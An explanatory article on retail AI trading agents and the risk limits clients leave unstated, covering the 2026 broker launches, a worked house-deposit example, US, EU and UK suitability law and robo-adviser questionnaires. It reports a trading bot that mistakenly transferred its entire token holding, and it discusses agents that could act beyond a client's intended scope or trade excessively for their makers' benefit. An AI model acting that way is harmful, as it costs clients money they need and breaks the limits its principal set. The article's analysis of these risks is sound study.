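# How AI agents that manage money can respect risk limits their clients never stated

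## What clients leave unsaid when an AI agent manages their money

An AI trading agent is a program, usually a large language model with access to a brokerage account, that buys and sells according to instructions in ordinary language. Its principal, or client, is the person or institution whose money it handles. Clients tend to tell an agent what they hope to gain, but they often leave out how much they could lose before a plan failed, when they will need the money, or what they would refuse to own. These are unstated limits, which the client holds or needs but has not told the agent about. An agent can follow its instructions exactly and still break one of these limits.

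This became a practical matter for small investors in 2026. On 31 March the American broker Public (2026) began rolling out agents to selected members, with a waiting list for the rest. On 27 May Robinhood (2026) released a trial version that let customers connect their own outside agent, at first only for shares. Coinbase introduced a tool for crypto trading on 11 June, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). On 23 June SoFi (2026) launched Composer, which turns everyday language into automated strategies. Its chief executive, Anthony Noto, told Reuters that customers can now build on an idea they can put in plain English (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Webull also released agents in 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared all five companies' terms and found that each leaves the investment risk with the customer.

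The largest step came on 29 September, when Robinhood announced agents inside its own app, which meant customers would no longer need outside software. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, but Robinhood (2026) wrote only "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The in-app agents were running by the earnings call of 27 October, though still at an early stage, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the call.

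Robinhood's customers are adopting agent accounts quickly but keeping small sums in them. They had opened more than 70,000 by early July, The Information reported, and by late September more than 150,000 customers had one, or about one in 190. In late October those accounts held over $250 million, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform. That is roughly $1,700 per customer with an agent account, based on the September headcount, and less if the headcount has grown since. Robinhood also says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts described these uses as transactions, but a tool use can be just a price lookup.

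Some instructions to these agents leave little unsaid. "Buy $200 of Ford stock", an example from Roberts, fixes both the asset and the most the client can lose. The sample prompts that Public printed at its launch vary in how much they specify. In one, the client asks for $5,000 a month in covered call premiums, which are fees for selling other investors the right to buy the client's shares at a set price. If the shares fall, the client bears the loss less the fee, and the prompt sets no maximum loss. Another has the agent buy same-day options whenever a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index drops more than 1% in the first half hour of trading. These options can expire worthless by the evening, and the prompt sets no budget. A third does set a limit, because the agent invests only what the client's current account holds above $20,000.

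Public's software asks follow-up questions before an agent starts. As the company describes them, these questions settle the workflow's timing, triggers and conditions, not the client's circumstances. Under Public's terms, the agent then runs until the client or the company stops it, so a limit left out on the first day can stay missing for months.

An accident in February shows that an emphatic instruction can tell an agent very little. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built a crypto-trading bot named Lobstar Wilde, gave it $50,000 and, according to Finder, told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holding of a memecoin, a token whose price depends on little but attention. The bot valued the tokens at about $250,000; the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings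 Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gives $441,000. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports Pash's explanation that a session reset wiped the agent's record of its balance, and the agent then mistook all 52.4 million tokens for a new purchase.

This was an execution error. The bot lost track of what it owned, rather than misjudging how much risk Pash was willing to run. But the instruction to "make no mistakes" set no maximum payment or minimum balance to check a transfer against. A cap of a few hundred dollars, enforced by software that did not depend on the agent's memory, would have stopped the transfer.

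### Tolerance, capacity, liquidity and mandate

Finance has separate names for the things such instructions omit, and it is worth keeping them apart because they can pull in opposite directions.

Risk tolerance is how much loss or uncertainty a client is willing to accept, which is a matter of temperament. Risk capacity is how much the client can lose without missing a financial need, and it depends on their income, savings, debts and when they will need the money. A 35-year-old surgeon with a secure salary may have the capacity to lose half her savings but lie awake over a 10% fall. A gambler with three months' rent in the bank may be comfortable with losses he can't absorb. Using the lower of the two as the limit is cautious and usually works, but a nervous saver who holds only cash for thirty years may never see a loss and still reach retirement with too little.

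A liquidity need is an amount of cash the client must have by a certain date. Even a wealthy client can fall short: someone whose whole fortune is in a building may be unable to pay a tax bill in April. Selling an asset can also raise less than its quoted price suggests. DEXTools reported that the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens realised only about $40,000 from them, because the market was too thin to absorb the sale at the quoted price.

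A mandate is the purpose and limits, written or understood, under which an agent or manager may invest. Individuals rarely write one. Institutions generally do, but their written mandates still leave things out. For example, a charitable foundation's policy might require at least 70% in equities and forbid tobacco, but not mention that large grants fall due every June. If markets fall that spring, a manager who keeps to the written minimum will have to sell shares near the bottom to pay the grants. Written mandates also become outdated. One from a few years ago may not mention perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Robinhood announced these for American customers on the same evening as its agents.

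### Four measures of risk

Drawdown is the percentage fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point to a later low. An account that opens at $60,000, rises to $66,000 and then falls to $49,500 has had a drawdown of 25%, although the client has lost only 17.5% of what they put in.

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that an account has a stated probability of not exceeding over a set period. Suppose an account faces 100 equally likely outcomes over the next month, and the six worst are losses of $4,500, $5,000, $6,000, $7,000, $9,000 and $13,000. Its one-month VaR at 95% is $4,500, because the loss is no more than that in 95 of the 100 outcomes. The standard criticism of VaR is that it ignores the size of the losses beyond it. In this example, it would still be $4,500 if the worst loss were $60,000 instead of $13,000. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects the size of those losses because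 it is their average, which here is $8,000 across the five worst outcomes.

The Sharpe ratio measures return per unit of risk. It is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of that excess return. A fund that returns 8% a year on average while Treasury bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 4/16, or 0.25. If a client puts only 60% of the money in the fund and the rest in Treasury bills, the excess return drops to 2.4% and the standard deviation to 9.6%, so the ratio is still 0.25. The two portfolios have the same score, but the difference in risk matters a great deal to a client with a large payment to make.

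### The house deposit

Suppose a client moves $60,000 into an account managed by an AI agent and types "grow this", without mentioning that they need $45,000 of it for a house deposit in 14 months. The client can afford to lose at most $15,000, or 25% of the account. This is their risk capacity, and it is the limit they left unstated.

Suppose the agent takes "grow" to mean as much growth as possible and buys only equities. A fall of 34%, about as much as the S&P 500 fell between 19 February and 23 March 2020, leaves the client with $39,600, which is $5,400 short of the deposit. With 60% in equities and 40% in cash, the same fall leaves $47,760, which still covers the deposit. More generally, if w is the share in equities and f is the fall, the account ends at 60,000 × (1 − w × f), ignoring interest on the cash. It stays at or above $45,000 as long as w × f is no more than 0.25. For a fall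 of 34%, the agent can hold up to about 73% in equities.

| Share in equities | Left after a 34% fall | Left after a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $39,600 | $30,000 |
| 60% | $47,760 | $42,000 |
| 25% | $54,900 | $52,500 |

A 60/40 split would not protect the deposit in every crash. The S&P 500 lost about half its value between October 2007 and November 2008, and a loss on that scale would have left the account short of the $45,000 needed for the deposit. After a steady 34% fall in equities, an agent that kept rebalancing to 60% on the way down, as many investment plans prescribe, would have about $46,800 left, compared with $47,760 without rebalancing. To protect the deposit against any fall, the agent can hold at most 25% of the account in equities, which means setting aside the $45,000 and investing no more than the rest.

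Which of these the client would want depends on how sure they need to be of having the money, which they also have not said. Someone whose parents would cover a gap might reasonably choose 60%, but someone who has signed a contract and would forfeit a payment by missing the date should choose a much safer option. So even an agent that knew about the house would not know the client's full risk limit.

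An all-equity account opened at the February 2020 peak and left alone would have had the deposit on the day it was needed, but only by luck, because the index had returned to its February level by August. A fall of the same size in the thirteenth month would leave no time to recover. Holding everything in cash protects the deposit but ignores the one thing the client did ask for, even though $15,000 was available to take risks with.

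The problem is the date when the client needs the money, and it has little to do with risk tolerance. The client may be calm about a 34% fall and would truthfully say so if the agent asked.

Some clients may already state a limit by choosing how much to put in a dedicated account. Agentic accounts at Robinhood start at zero, so the amount a customer moves in may be the amount they can afford to lose. With an average balance of $1,700 or less, this is probably true for many of them. It isn't true for the house buyer, who moved the money in because they wanted it to grow, not because they could spare it. It will also be true less often as agents take on standing jobs such as sweeping spare cash out of a bank account every month.

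### Why clients do not say

Many clients do not know which facts matter. The house buyer thinks of the deposit as something to discuss with the bank and the seller. Nobody has taught them that it also determines how many shares they should hold. Products that promise investing in plain English will attract the people who have not learned this.

Clients may also leave risk limits unstated because they lack experience. Someone who began investing after 2020 may never have seen their savings fall by a third, so any figure they gave for the loss they could stand would be a guess about how it would feel. Similarly, the board of a foundation that has never had to raise cash in a falling market is unlikely to have written a rule for doing so.

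Some limits seem too obvious to mention. Few people would tell a human adviser not to gamble with the money they've saved for a house, because it would sound insulting. Leaving such a limit unstated is riskier with an AI agent, because the client is assuming the agent understands it without ever having checked.

The design of the products adds to the problem. The customer names the agent, opens its account, picks a model and describes a strategy, and the agent trades, in Robinhood's words, "within the strategy and limits you set". Platforms offer spending caps and trade approvals, but clients can set only the limits they have thought of. When Robinhood launched the service in May, its risk disclosure warned that agents can "misinterpret instructions" and can act on incomplete information. The house buyer's problem is the second of these, because an agent that puts all $60,000 into equities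 has arguably interpreted "grow this" well.

Economists have studied what agreements between people leave unsaid. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, applied this work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every circumstance. Real contracts are never complete because the parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, courts cannot verify some of the things that matter, and sometimes both sides prefer to settle a point later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. More careful drafting helps, but it cannot cover every circumstance.

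Incomplete contracts between people still work because people fill the gaps from outside the text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The reward does not mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract also omits the vase would walk around it. The worker knows what employers generally want, how local law and custom treat a broken vase, and what the boss would have said if asked. These implied terms are as much a part of the job as the written ones, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build AI that can find them and act on them.

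The vase analogy only partly fits money. Anyone in the room can see a vase, and nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't be broken. Some financial limits are just as widely agreed on. Hardly any client wants an agent to stake all their savings on one memecoin, and an agent could learn that from shared norms. But the house deposit is a private fact, and an agent can't learn the $45,000 figure or the date 14 months away from norms, however well it knows them. It can learn from them that a sum this size often has a purpose, and that a competent adviser would find out what it was before buying anything.

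## What advisers must find out by law, and whether AI agents are covered

A human adviser who put the house buyer's $60,000 into equities without asking what the money was for would probably break the rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. All three require advisers to find out the facts that determine how much risk a client can take. But the most extensive of these duties apply only when a firm gives advice, makes a recommendation or manages money at its own discretion. Robinhood maintains that hosting an agent is not advice and that every decision the agent makes is the customer's.

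### How agency law reads an instruction

Anyone who acts for someone else (the principal), from an estate agent to a fund manager, comes under the general law of agency. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's summary of it, the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal's words and conduct express or imply, and whatever else is needed to achieve the principal's objectives, "as the agent reasonably understands" them. If the agent knows that the principal uses a phrase in an unusual way, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of and the loyalty the agent owes the principal.

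The agent's authority depends on how it understands the instruction when it decides how to act, which may be long after the client gave it. If the house buyer mentions in the third month that a seller has accepted their offer, "grow this" authorises less from then on, even though nobody has changed the instruction.

Section 2.02 is weak on unstated limits because it depends on what the agent already knows. An agent can't tell from "grow this" that the client plans a purchase in 14 months. The duty to find out more comes mainly from financial regulation.

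### What American brokers and advisers must ask

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, has a know-your-customer rule, Rule 2090, that applies to every account, even if the broker never recommends anything. When an account opens and for as long as it lasts, the broker must use reasonable diligence to know the "essential facts" about the customer and about the authority of each person acting for that customer. But FINRA defines essential facts as only those a firm needs to service the account, follow special handling instructions, understand who has authority and comply with the law, which leaves out the customer's risk tolerance.

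Rule 2111, on suitability, requires a broker to try to establish a customer's investment profile before recommending a trade or strategy. The profile covers age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs, risk tolerance, and anything else the customer discloses. The broker can skip an item only with a documented reason for thinking it irrelevant. Asking the house buyer about either time horizon or liquidity needs would have revealed the deposit.

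FINRA divides suitability into three obligations. Reasonable-basis suitability means that the broker understands the product and has grounds to think it suits at least some investors. Customer-specific suitability means that the product suits the particular customer. Quantitative suitability means that the trades are not excessive taken together, even if each would be fine alone. An all-equity fund easily meets the first obligation but fails the second for a customer who needs three-quarters of the money next year.

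In June 2020, Regulation Best Interest, a stricter rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), replaced Rule 2111 for recommendations to people investing for personal, family or household purposes. Its care obligation keeps Rule 2111's three-part structure and list of profile factors, but the broker must now weigh a recommendation's risks, rewards and costs and have reason to believe it is in the customer's best interest. The broker has no general duty to monitor the account afterwards unless it has agreed to.

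Investment advisers, who are paid for advice rather than for executing trades, owe a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. In its 2019 interpretation of that duty, the SEC wrote that an adviser to an individual must make a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, sophistication, experience and goals, and must update this information as circumstances change. The adviser must also monitor the portfolio throughout the relationship. Adviser and client can narrow the relationship by informed agreement, but a contract can't waive the duty altogether. Robo-advisers registered with the SEC owe the same duty, and the SEC has brought cases against several.

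### What happens when the client does not answer

American and European rules differ most over a client who doesn't answer the adviser's questions. FINRA's guidance lets a broker make a recommendation if the information it does have provides a reasonable basis. Under the EU's main investment law, MiFID II, a firm that lacks the necessary information may not recommend anything.

MiFID II requires firms to assess suitability when they give investment advice or manage portfolios. The firm must learn about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses), and objectives (including risk tolerance). The law thus distinguishes capacity for loss from risk tolerance, and an investment has to satisfy both. The detailed regulation under the directive also lists what this information includes: regular income, liquid assets, regular financial commitments, how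 long the client wishes to hold the investment, and what it is for. A firm may not discourage a client from providing any of this. It can normally rely on the client's answers unless it knows or should know that they are plainly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, advises firms in its guidelines not to rely too heavily on clients' assessments of themselves. Giving clients a practical example and seeing how they interpret it is more useful than asking whether they understand risk. Questions about risk tolerance should cover how large a loss the client would accept over a given period. Firms should also look for contradictory answers, for example from a client who wants high returns, no losses and the money back in a year.

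The same detailed regulation contains the clearest sentence about software in any of these rules. When a firm gives advice or manages a portfolio through an automated system, its responsibility for the suitability assessment "shall not be reduced" by the use of that system.

British law inherited most of this and added the Consumer Duty in July 2023. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers in pursuing their financial objectives. It applies to firms that can materially influence those outcomes, whether or not they give advice, so it covers an ordinary trading app. Unlike a suitability rule, it doesn't list the facts a firm must collect. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), also accepts that a firm need not protect customers from risks it reasonably believes they have understood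 and accepted. The house buyer understood that shares can fall, but nobody had told them that a fall could mean losing the house. How much a firm must do to help customers understand what a loss would mean for their own plans is open to argument.

### The Unilever pension fund and the meaning of "3%"

Institutions get less of this protection because regulators expect them to look after themselves. Under Rule 2111, a broker can satisfy the customer-specific test for an institution, such as a company with at least $50 million in assets, if the broker reasonably believes the client can evaluate the risks and the client confirms that it is using its own judgment. A European firm can assume that a professional client has the necessary knowledge. The SEC wrote in 2019 that an adviser running a specific mandate for an institution need not keep updating the client's objectives unless their agreement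 requires it. Institutions therefore rely almost entirely on the written mandate for protection.

A British case from 2001 was about what such a mandate meant. Unilever's pension fund had about £1 billion with Mercury Asset Management. Mercury's target was to beat a benchmark by 1 percentage point a year, and the mandate included a downside tolerance, under which returns were not to fall more than 3 points below the benchmark over any four successive quarters. Between January 1997 and March 1998, the portfolio fell more than 10 points behind the benchmark, and the trustees sued for about £130 million.

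They argued that Mercury had been negligent because it had taken concentrated positions, failed to supervise the person running the portfolio, and not kept risk consistent with the tolerance. They did not claim that Mercury had guaranteed the 3%. Mercury answered that poor returns do not prove negligence, that its style of investing had been out of favour, and that the figure was an aim. After some weeks of evidence in the High Court, Merrill Lynch, which had bought Mercury, settled in December 2001 without admitting liability. Newspapers put the payment at about £70 million. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on what a downside tolerance obliges a manager to do.

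The mandate gave the size of the shortfall to avoid but no probability, so it allowed very different portfolios. Tracking error is the standard deviation of the gap between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's. A manager who expects to beat the benchmark by 1 point breaches the tolerance by coming in 4 points below that expectation. If the gaps follow a normal distribution and the trustees would accept a breach in one year out of 20, the tracking error can be at most 4 ÷ 1.645, or about 2.4%. If they would accept a breach in one year out of six, it can be 4%.

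Mercury's result is hard to reconcile with the stricter reading. At a tracking error of 2.4%, trailing by 10 points over 15 months would be more than four standard deviations from the expected result. At 4%, the chance of it would still be less than 1 in 100. Real returns are extreme more often than a normal distribution implies, so these figures don't prove negligence, but they explain why the trustees thought they had a case. An AI agent working to a mandate with the same clause would also have to choose a probability, and it would do better to ask the trustees for one than to pick it without telling them.

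### Which duties reach a self-directed account

In a self-directed account, the customer makes the decisions and the broker carries them out. Of the six duties in the table, the three that require a firm to ask about the client's finances and goals do not apply to these accounts.

| Duty | What triggers it | Does it cover self-directed trading? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2090 | Opening or keeping an account | Yes, but it does not extend to risk tolerance |
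| Regulation Best Interest | A broker's recommendation to a retail customer | No |
| US adviser's fiduciary duty | Investment advice for pay | No |
| MiFID II suitability | Advice or portfolio management | No |
| MiFID II appropriateness | An order for a complex product without advice | Yes, but the firm asks only about knowledge and experience |
| UK Consumer Duty | Material influence over a retail customer's outcome | Yes |

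Robinhood treats its agents' trading as self-directed. Its *Agentic Trading overview*, which covers agents that customers bring from outside, describes the account as a "self-directed, individual investing account" and states that "all investment decisions are yours". The company does not guarantee the "suitability" of anything an agent produces. At the May launch, it also wrote that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. Robinhood takes a similar view of the agents it has hosted in its own app since the autumn. According to Roberts, the company likens their suggestions and actions to the customer asking the internet or a friend.

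The label is accurate for some instructions. A customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of a named share whenever it falls 2% in a day has made the decision, and the software only waits for the price. But the company's overview also includes a prompt that asks the agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". In that case the customer chooses only the theme, and the agent chooses the companies, the amounts and the timing. Most people would say that a human broker who did this was managing the customer's money.

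The friend comparison also fits the service poorly, because a friend does not usually hold the account, place the order or charge for the conversation. An outside agent connected to Robinhood can read all of the customer's accounts, positions, past orders and watchlists, although it can trade only in its own account. These records cover the customer's other investments, one of the profile factors in Rule 2111, and are relevant to several more. An agent may therefore see more of a client's finances than many human brokers do, but nobody has a clear duty to make it use that information.

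Robinhood also offers a regulated alternative, Robinhood Strategies, whose portfolios are managed by a subsidiary registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. That subsidiary owes a fiduciary duty to a customer who invests $60,000 with it. If the customer instead moves the money to an AI agent and types "grow this", then according to Robinhood they are trading for themselves.

### Whose advice is it?

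FINRA's commentary on Rule 2111 states that a broker cannot disclaim its responsibilities under the suitability rule. Whether the duty applies to what an AI agent does therefore depends on whether the agent's action counts as the broker's recommendation, whatever the terms of service say.

The SEC judges from the circumstances whether a message is a recommendation, including whether it could reasonably be taken as a call to action. A message tailored to one customer is more likely to qualify. If an agent reads a customer's holdings and then suggests buying particular shares, its suggestion would seem to meet the test had a broker's employee sent it. It is harder to decide whose recommendation it is. Under the Restatement's commentary, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. On that view, an outside agent that the customer has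 chosen and connected is the customer's instrument, which supports Robinhood's position. But an agent that Robinhood hosts, on a model from a menu Robinhood selected, could be described as the broker's instrument.

*Agents at the Gate* (2026), a LexBlog article by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, raises the same problem under the Advisers Act. If an autonomous system that trades for an individual is giving investment advice, the adviser might be the developer, the platform or the company licensing the tool. The lawyers expect the SEC may have to settle this case by case through enforcement. Payment could matter, because the Act covers people who advise for compensation. It exempts brokers only if their advice is incidental to their brokerage and they receive no special compensation for it. Robinhood planned to offer one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026 and to charge the standard rate per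 token for others. A separate charge for using the agent would make the exemption harder to rely on, though no court has considered the point.

In the EU, a firm could not avoid the suitability rules just by arguing that its agent gives no "advice", because the rules also apply to portfolio management, which MiFID II defines by the manager's discretion. In copy trading, a platform automatically repeats another investor's trades in the client's account. ESMA has treated this as portfolio management when the client does not approve each trade, and the FCA takes a similar view. An agent that picks its own trades and executes them without confirmation seems to have at least as much discretion, so a European or British version of the service might well need a full suitability assessment. If the client approved every order, the firm could argue that it was not managing the portfolio, but it would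 then have to show that the agent's proposals were not advice.

### American regulators have left the question open

On 23 June 2026, House Democrats led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. They used the vocabulary of the suitability rules, warning that models may fail to understand an investor's financial situation, risk tolerance, horizon or liquidity needs (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July. The sixth is whether a customer's use of an outside agent changes or removes the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also asked when a developer would have to register as an adviser, and whether the SEC has required or recommended funding limits, position limits or trade approvals.

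The blog elmerdata.ai (2026), in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, had found no public reply to the letter by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. Little can be inferred from this, because the letter was a request, its signatories were then in the minority, and agencies often reply privately or late.

Atkins had already stated a general principle in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*: firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". As elmerdata.ai points out, this covers a broker that builds and supplies its own agent, but it is much less clear who "deploys" an agent when a developer makes the model, a broker provides the account and a customer connects the two. The second arrangement was a fair description of the market in August, but Robinhood, the largest service, has since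 moved closer to the first with its in-app agents.

Other SEC statements suggest the same conclusion but don't establish it. In February, Brian Daly, who directs the division that oversees advisers, acknowledged that it was unresolved whether AI tools could count as marketing or investment advice, or require registration, according to Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported that by October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for AI guidance. In April, SEC staff explained when the provider of a crypto trading interface can avoid registering as a broker. They separated technology from broker functions such as execution, order routing, custody and discretion, according to McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user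 interfaces*. The statement covers only crypto interfaces, but if the staff applied the same reasoning to shares, an agent that chooses trades would be hard to present as a mere interface.

In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology to steer investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Foster and his colleagues asked the agency to return to the subject. For now it is relying on its existing rules, and its examiners' plans for 2027 include new reviews of brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026).

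FINRA came closest to naming the problem of unstated limits when its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". The word "intended" covers an agent that stays within its permissions but does something the user never meant. FINRA suggested that firms track what agents do, restrict their access and decide where a human should step in. But it was addressing brokers about their own use of agents, and the report created no new obligations. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), published two months earlier by the law firm Debevoise, concluded more firmly that existing duties apply in full when a registered firm uses AI to produce recommendations. The firm could still argue that the recommendations are not its own.

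### Britain starts from the customer's outcome

The FCA has also decided against special rules for AI and plans to rely on its existing frameworks. It commissioned a review from one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, who looked at a future in which AI systems execute financial decisions within parameters their users have agreed. Mills made seven priority recommendations but did not propose AI-specific regulation or a wholesale reform of the rules, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

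In late November 2026 the FCA set out what this means for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The fullest account is Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Regulated firms and their senior managers stay responsible for AI whether they built it or bought it. They should understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. A company cannot avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider. Where AI companies give disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial advice, the FCA expects operational safeguards to support them.

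The last of these differs from the American position, where platforms have so far relied heavily on the disclaimer. Under the Consumer Duty, a British customer also has less need to argue that the agent "recommended" anything, because a regulated firm that hosts an agent has to consider foreseeable harm whether or not it did. Losing money that a customer needs soon is among the most foreseeable investment harms. However, the FCA has not said that a firm must ask about a house deposit before it lets an agent trade.

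The FCA's advice to the public leaves part of the work to the customer. Consumers can approve each transaction or let an agent operate within predetermined limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 30 November 2026) reports the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. But the house buyer could approve every purchase of an equity fund and still lose the deposit.

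### The case for leaving customers alone

Critics sometimes underrate the case for the self-directed label. Adults may buy volatile shares without explaining why to a broker, and have done so online for decades. Requiring a suitability interview before every $200 order would be absurd, and would push customers with small accounts towards services without one. Robinhood offers optional caps and approvals, and warns customers that they could lose everything. The small average balance suggests that many already limit their risk by transferring only a little money.

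Foster and his colleagues reply that people trading through a registered broker reasonably expect certain protections, and that calling the agent a third-party tool puts those protections in doubt. Self-direction also assumes that the customer is directing the trades. This is clear when the customer names the share and the price, but much less clear when the instruction is "grow this" and the agent makes 40 trades in a morning.

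The duty to ask about a customer's limits should depend on whether the agent has discretion over the investments rather than on the name on the account. A broker can reasonably treat the agent as a tool for entering orders when the customer specifies the trade. But if the agent selects the investments, someone should have to ask at least when the customer will need the money and how much of it they can lose. Software that already holds conversations could easily ask these two questions, and doing so would have protected the house buyer. American law may already require this of in-app agents, but customers can't count on it until the SEC or a court says so.

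### What a fiduciary duty would ask of software

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, studies whether a language model could meet a fiduciary standard. In *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?* (2024), Lo and Jillian Ross write that a model would need financial expertise tailored to the client's situation, trustworthiness by the client's own ethical standards, and compliance with regulation. They worry that a model can deliver good and bad advice in the same pleasant, convincing tone. A client who hears a fluent answer has little reason to notice that the model never asked a necessary question.

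Lo and Ross suggest that a model could learn what breaches of trust look like from securities statutes, regulations and court cases, which record the many ways people have abused other people's money. This is promising for recurring misconduct, such as churning an account for commissions. It would also teach a model that an adviser should ask about liquidity needs. But the model might know this rule and still not follow it when a client is impatient to start trading, so someone would have to test its conduct as well as its knowledge.

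A fiduciary also owes the client loyalty, which means putting the client's interest first or disclosing and managing any conflict. But brokers commonly earn more when customers trade more, and a model supplier paid by the token earns more when the agent uses more tokens. An agent could keep within the client's risk limit and still trade too often because of how its makers set it up. A human adviser who does this can lose their licence and their savings. Software has no licence or savings to lose, so a company would have to owe any fiduciary duty for AI agents.

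## Risk questionnaires and the failures of robo-advisers

Robo-advisers have automated duties like these since about 2010. A robo-adviser converts a client's answers to a short questionnaire into a portfolio, then manages it by fixed rules. Because the rules are fixed, one can trace a single fact, such as the date of a house purchase, through the system and see where it stops affecting the portfolio.

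### From answers to a portfolio

The software scores each of the client's answers and uses the total to place the client in a risk band. It then buys that band's model portfolio, a ready-made mix of equity and bond funds. It later rebalances by selling some of what has risen and buying what has fallen, so that the mix stays close to its target. The broker Charles Schwab described its own service similarly in a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, saying that it recommends a portfolio based on the client's goals, time horizon and risk profile, and that automated rebalancing keeps the allocation consistent.

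In a 2016 report on digital advice, FINRA found that the questionnaires it reviewed had between four and twelve questions, covering personal details, finances, objectives, time horizon and risk tolerance. The form below is invented but covers the usual topics. Each answer earns up to four points. The client is the house buyer who has $60,000 and needs $45,000 of it in 14 months.

| Question | House buyer's answer | Points |
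|---|---|---|
| How old are you? | 32 | 4 |
| How secure is your income? | Fairly secure | 3 |
| What is your aim? | To grow my savings | 4 |
| When will you need most of this money? | Within two years | 0 |
| What would you do if your portfolio fell 20%? | Hold on | 3 |

Suppose the score sets the share of the account held in equities: 20% for a score of up to 4, 40% for 5 to 8, 60% for 9 to 12, 80% for 13 to 16, and 90% for anything higher. The house buyer scores 14 and gets 80%. A 34% fall in equities would then leave $43,680, which is $1,320 short of the deposit.

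The client truthfully answered that they would need the money next year, but their other four answers outweighed this one. If they had chosen "more than ten years", they would have scored 18 and held 90% in equities, only ten percentage points more. The flaw is that the questionnaire adds up the scores, so a high tolerance for risk can make up for a low capacity to take it.

A better form would use the date to cap the share held in equities. Schwab has long given investors a paper questionnaire that does this, directing anyone with a very short horizon to cash and short-term bonds, whatever they answer about risk. Wealthfront, a Californian robo-adviser, has used a compromise, scoring capacity and willingness to take risk separately and giving more weight to the lower score. With a cap at the 20% band, the house buyer would keep at least $48,000 even if equities became worthless, provided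 the rest held its value. Bonds might not, since the broad American bond market lost about 13% in 2022. Cash is therefore safer for a deposit.

The wording of a question can also make the questionnaire miss the deposit. The house buyer could honestly answer "more than ten years" to "How long do you plan to invest?" because they expect to keep investing after they move. No single horizon describes an account with two purposes. Some robo-advisers, including Betterment, let clients set up separate goals with separate dates. The house buyer could then keep $45,000 in cash and put 90% of the other $15,000 in equities. That $13,500 is 22.5% of the total, which is more than the 20% band allows, but the deposit would still be safe in any crash. This works only if the client thinks of the deposit as an investment goal and enters it.

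*To Advise, or Not to Advise* (Tertilt and Scholz, 2018) compared the questionnaires robo-advisers use with the portfolios they recommend, and found that some of the questions did not affect the client's risk category.

Rebalancing also causes a problem over time, because it keeps the mix constant as the date when the client needs the money gets closer. A client who truthfully answered "in five years" could hold the same share of equities four years later. Software can reduce that share as the date approaches, as retirement funds with a target year do, but only if it has stored the date as well as the score.

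### How much a risk score can tell

Even a well-designed form measures risk tolerance imprecisely. Researchers often use a 13-question test devised by John Grable and Ruth Lytton. *The Grable and Lytton Risk-Tolerance Scale* (Kuzniak, Rabbani and colleagues, 2015) puts the test's reliability at about 0.77, based on more than 160,000 responses. This figure reflects how well a person's answers to the different questions agree. It implies that about 23% of the variance in scores is noise, so the typical error is √0.23, or 0.48, of a standard deviation. If each risk band is one standard deviation wide and errors follow a normal distribution, a client whose true score is in the middle of a band has about a 30% chance of being put in the wrong band. For a client on the edge of a band, the chance is about 50%. A robo-adviser that asks only one or two questions about risk tolerance will probably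 do worse.

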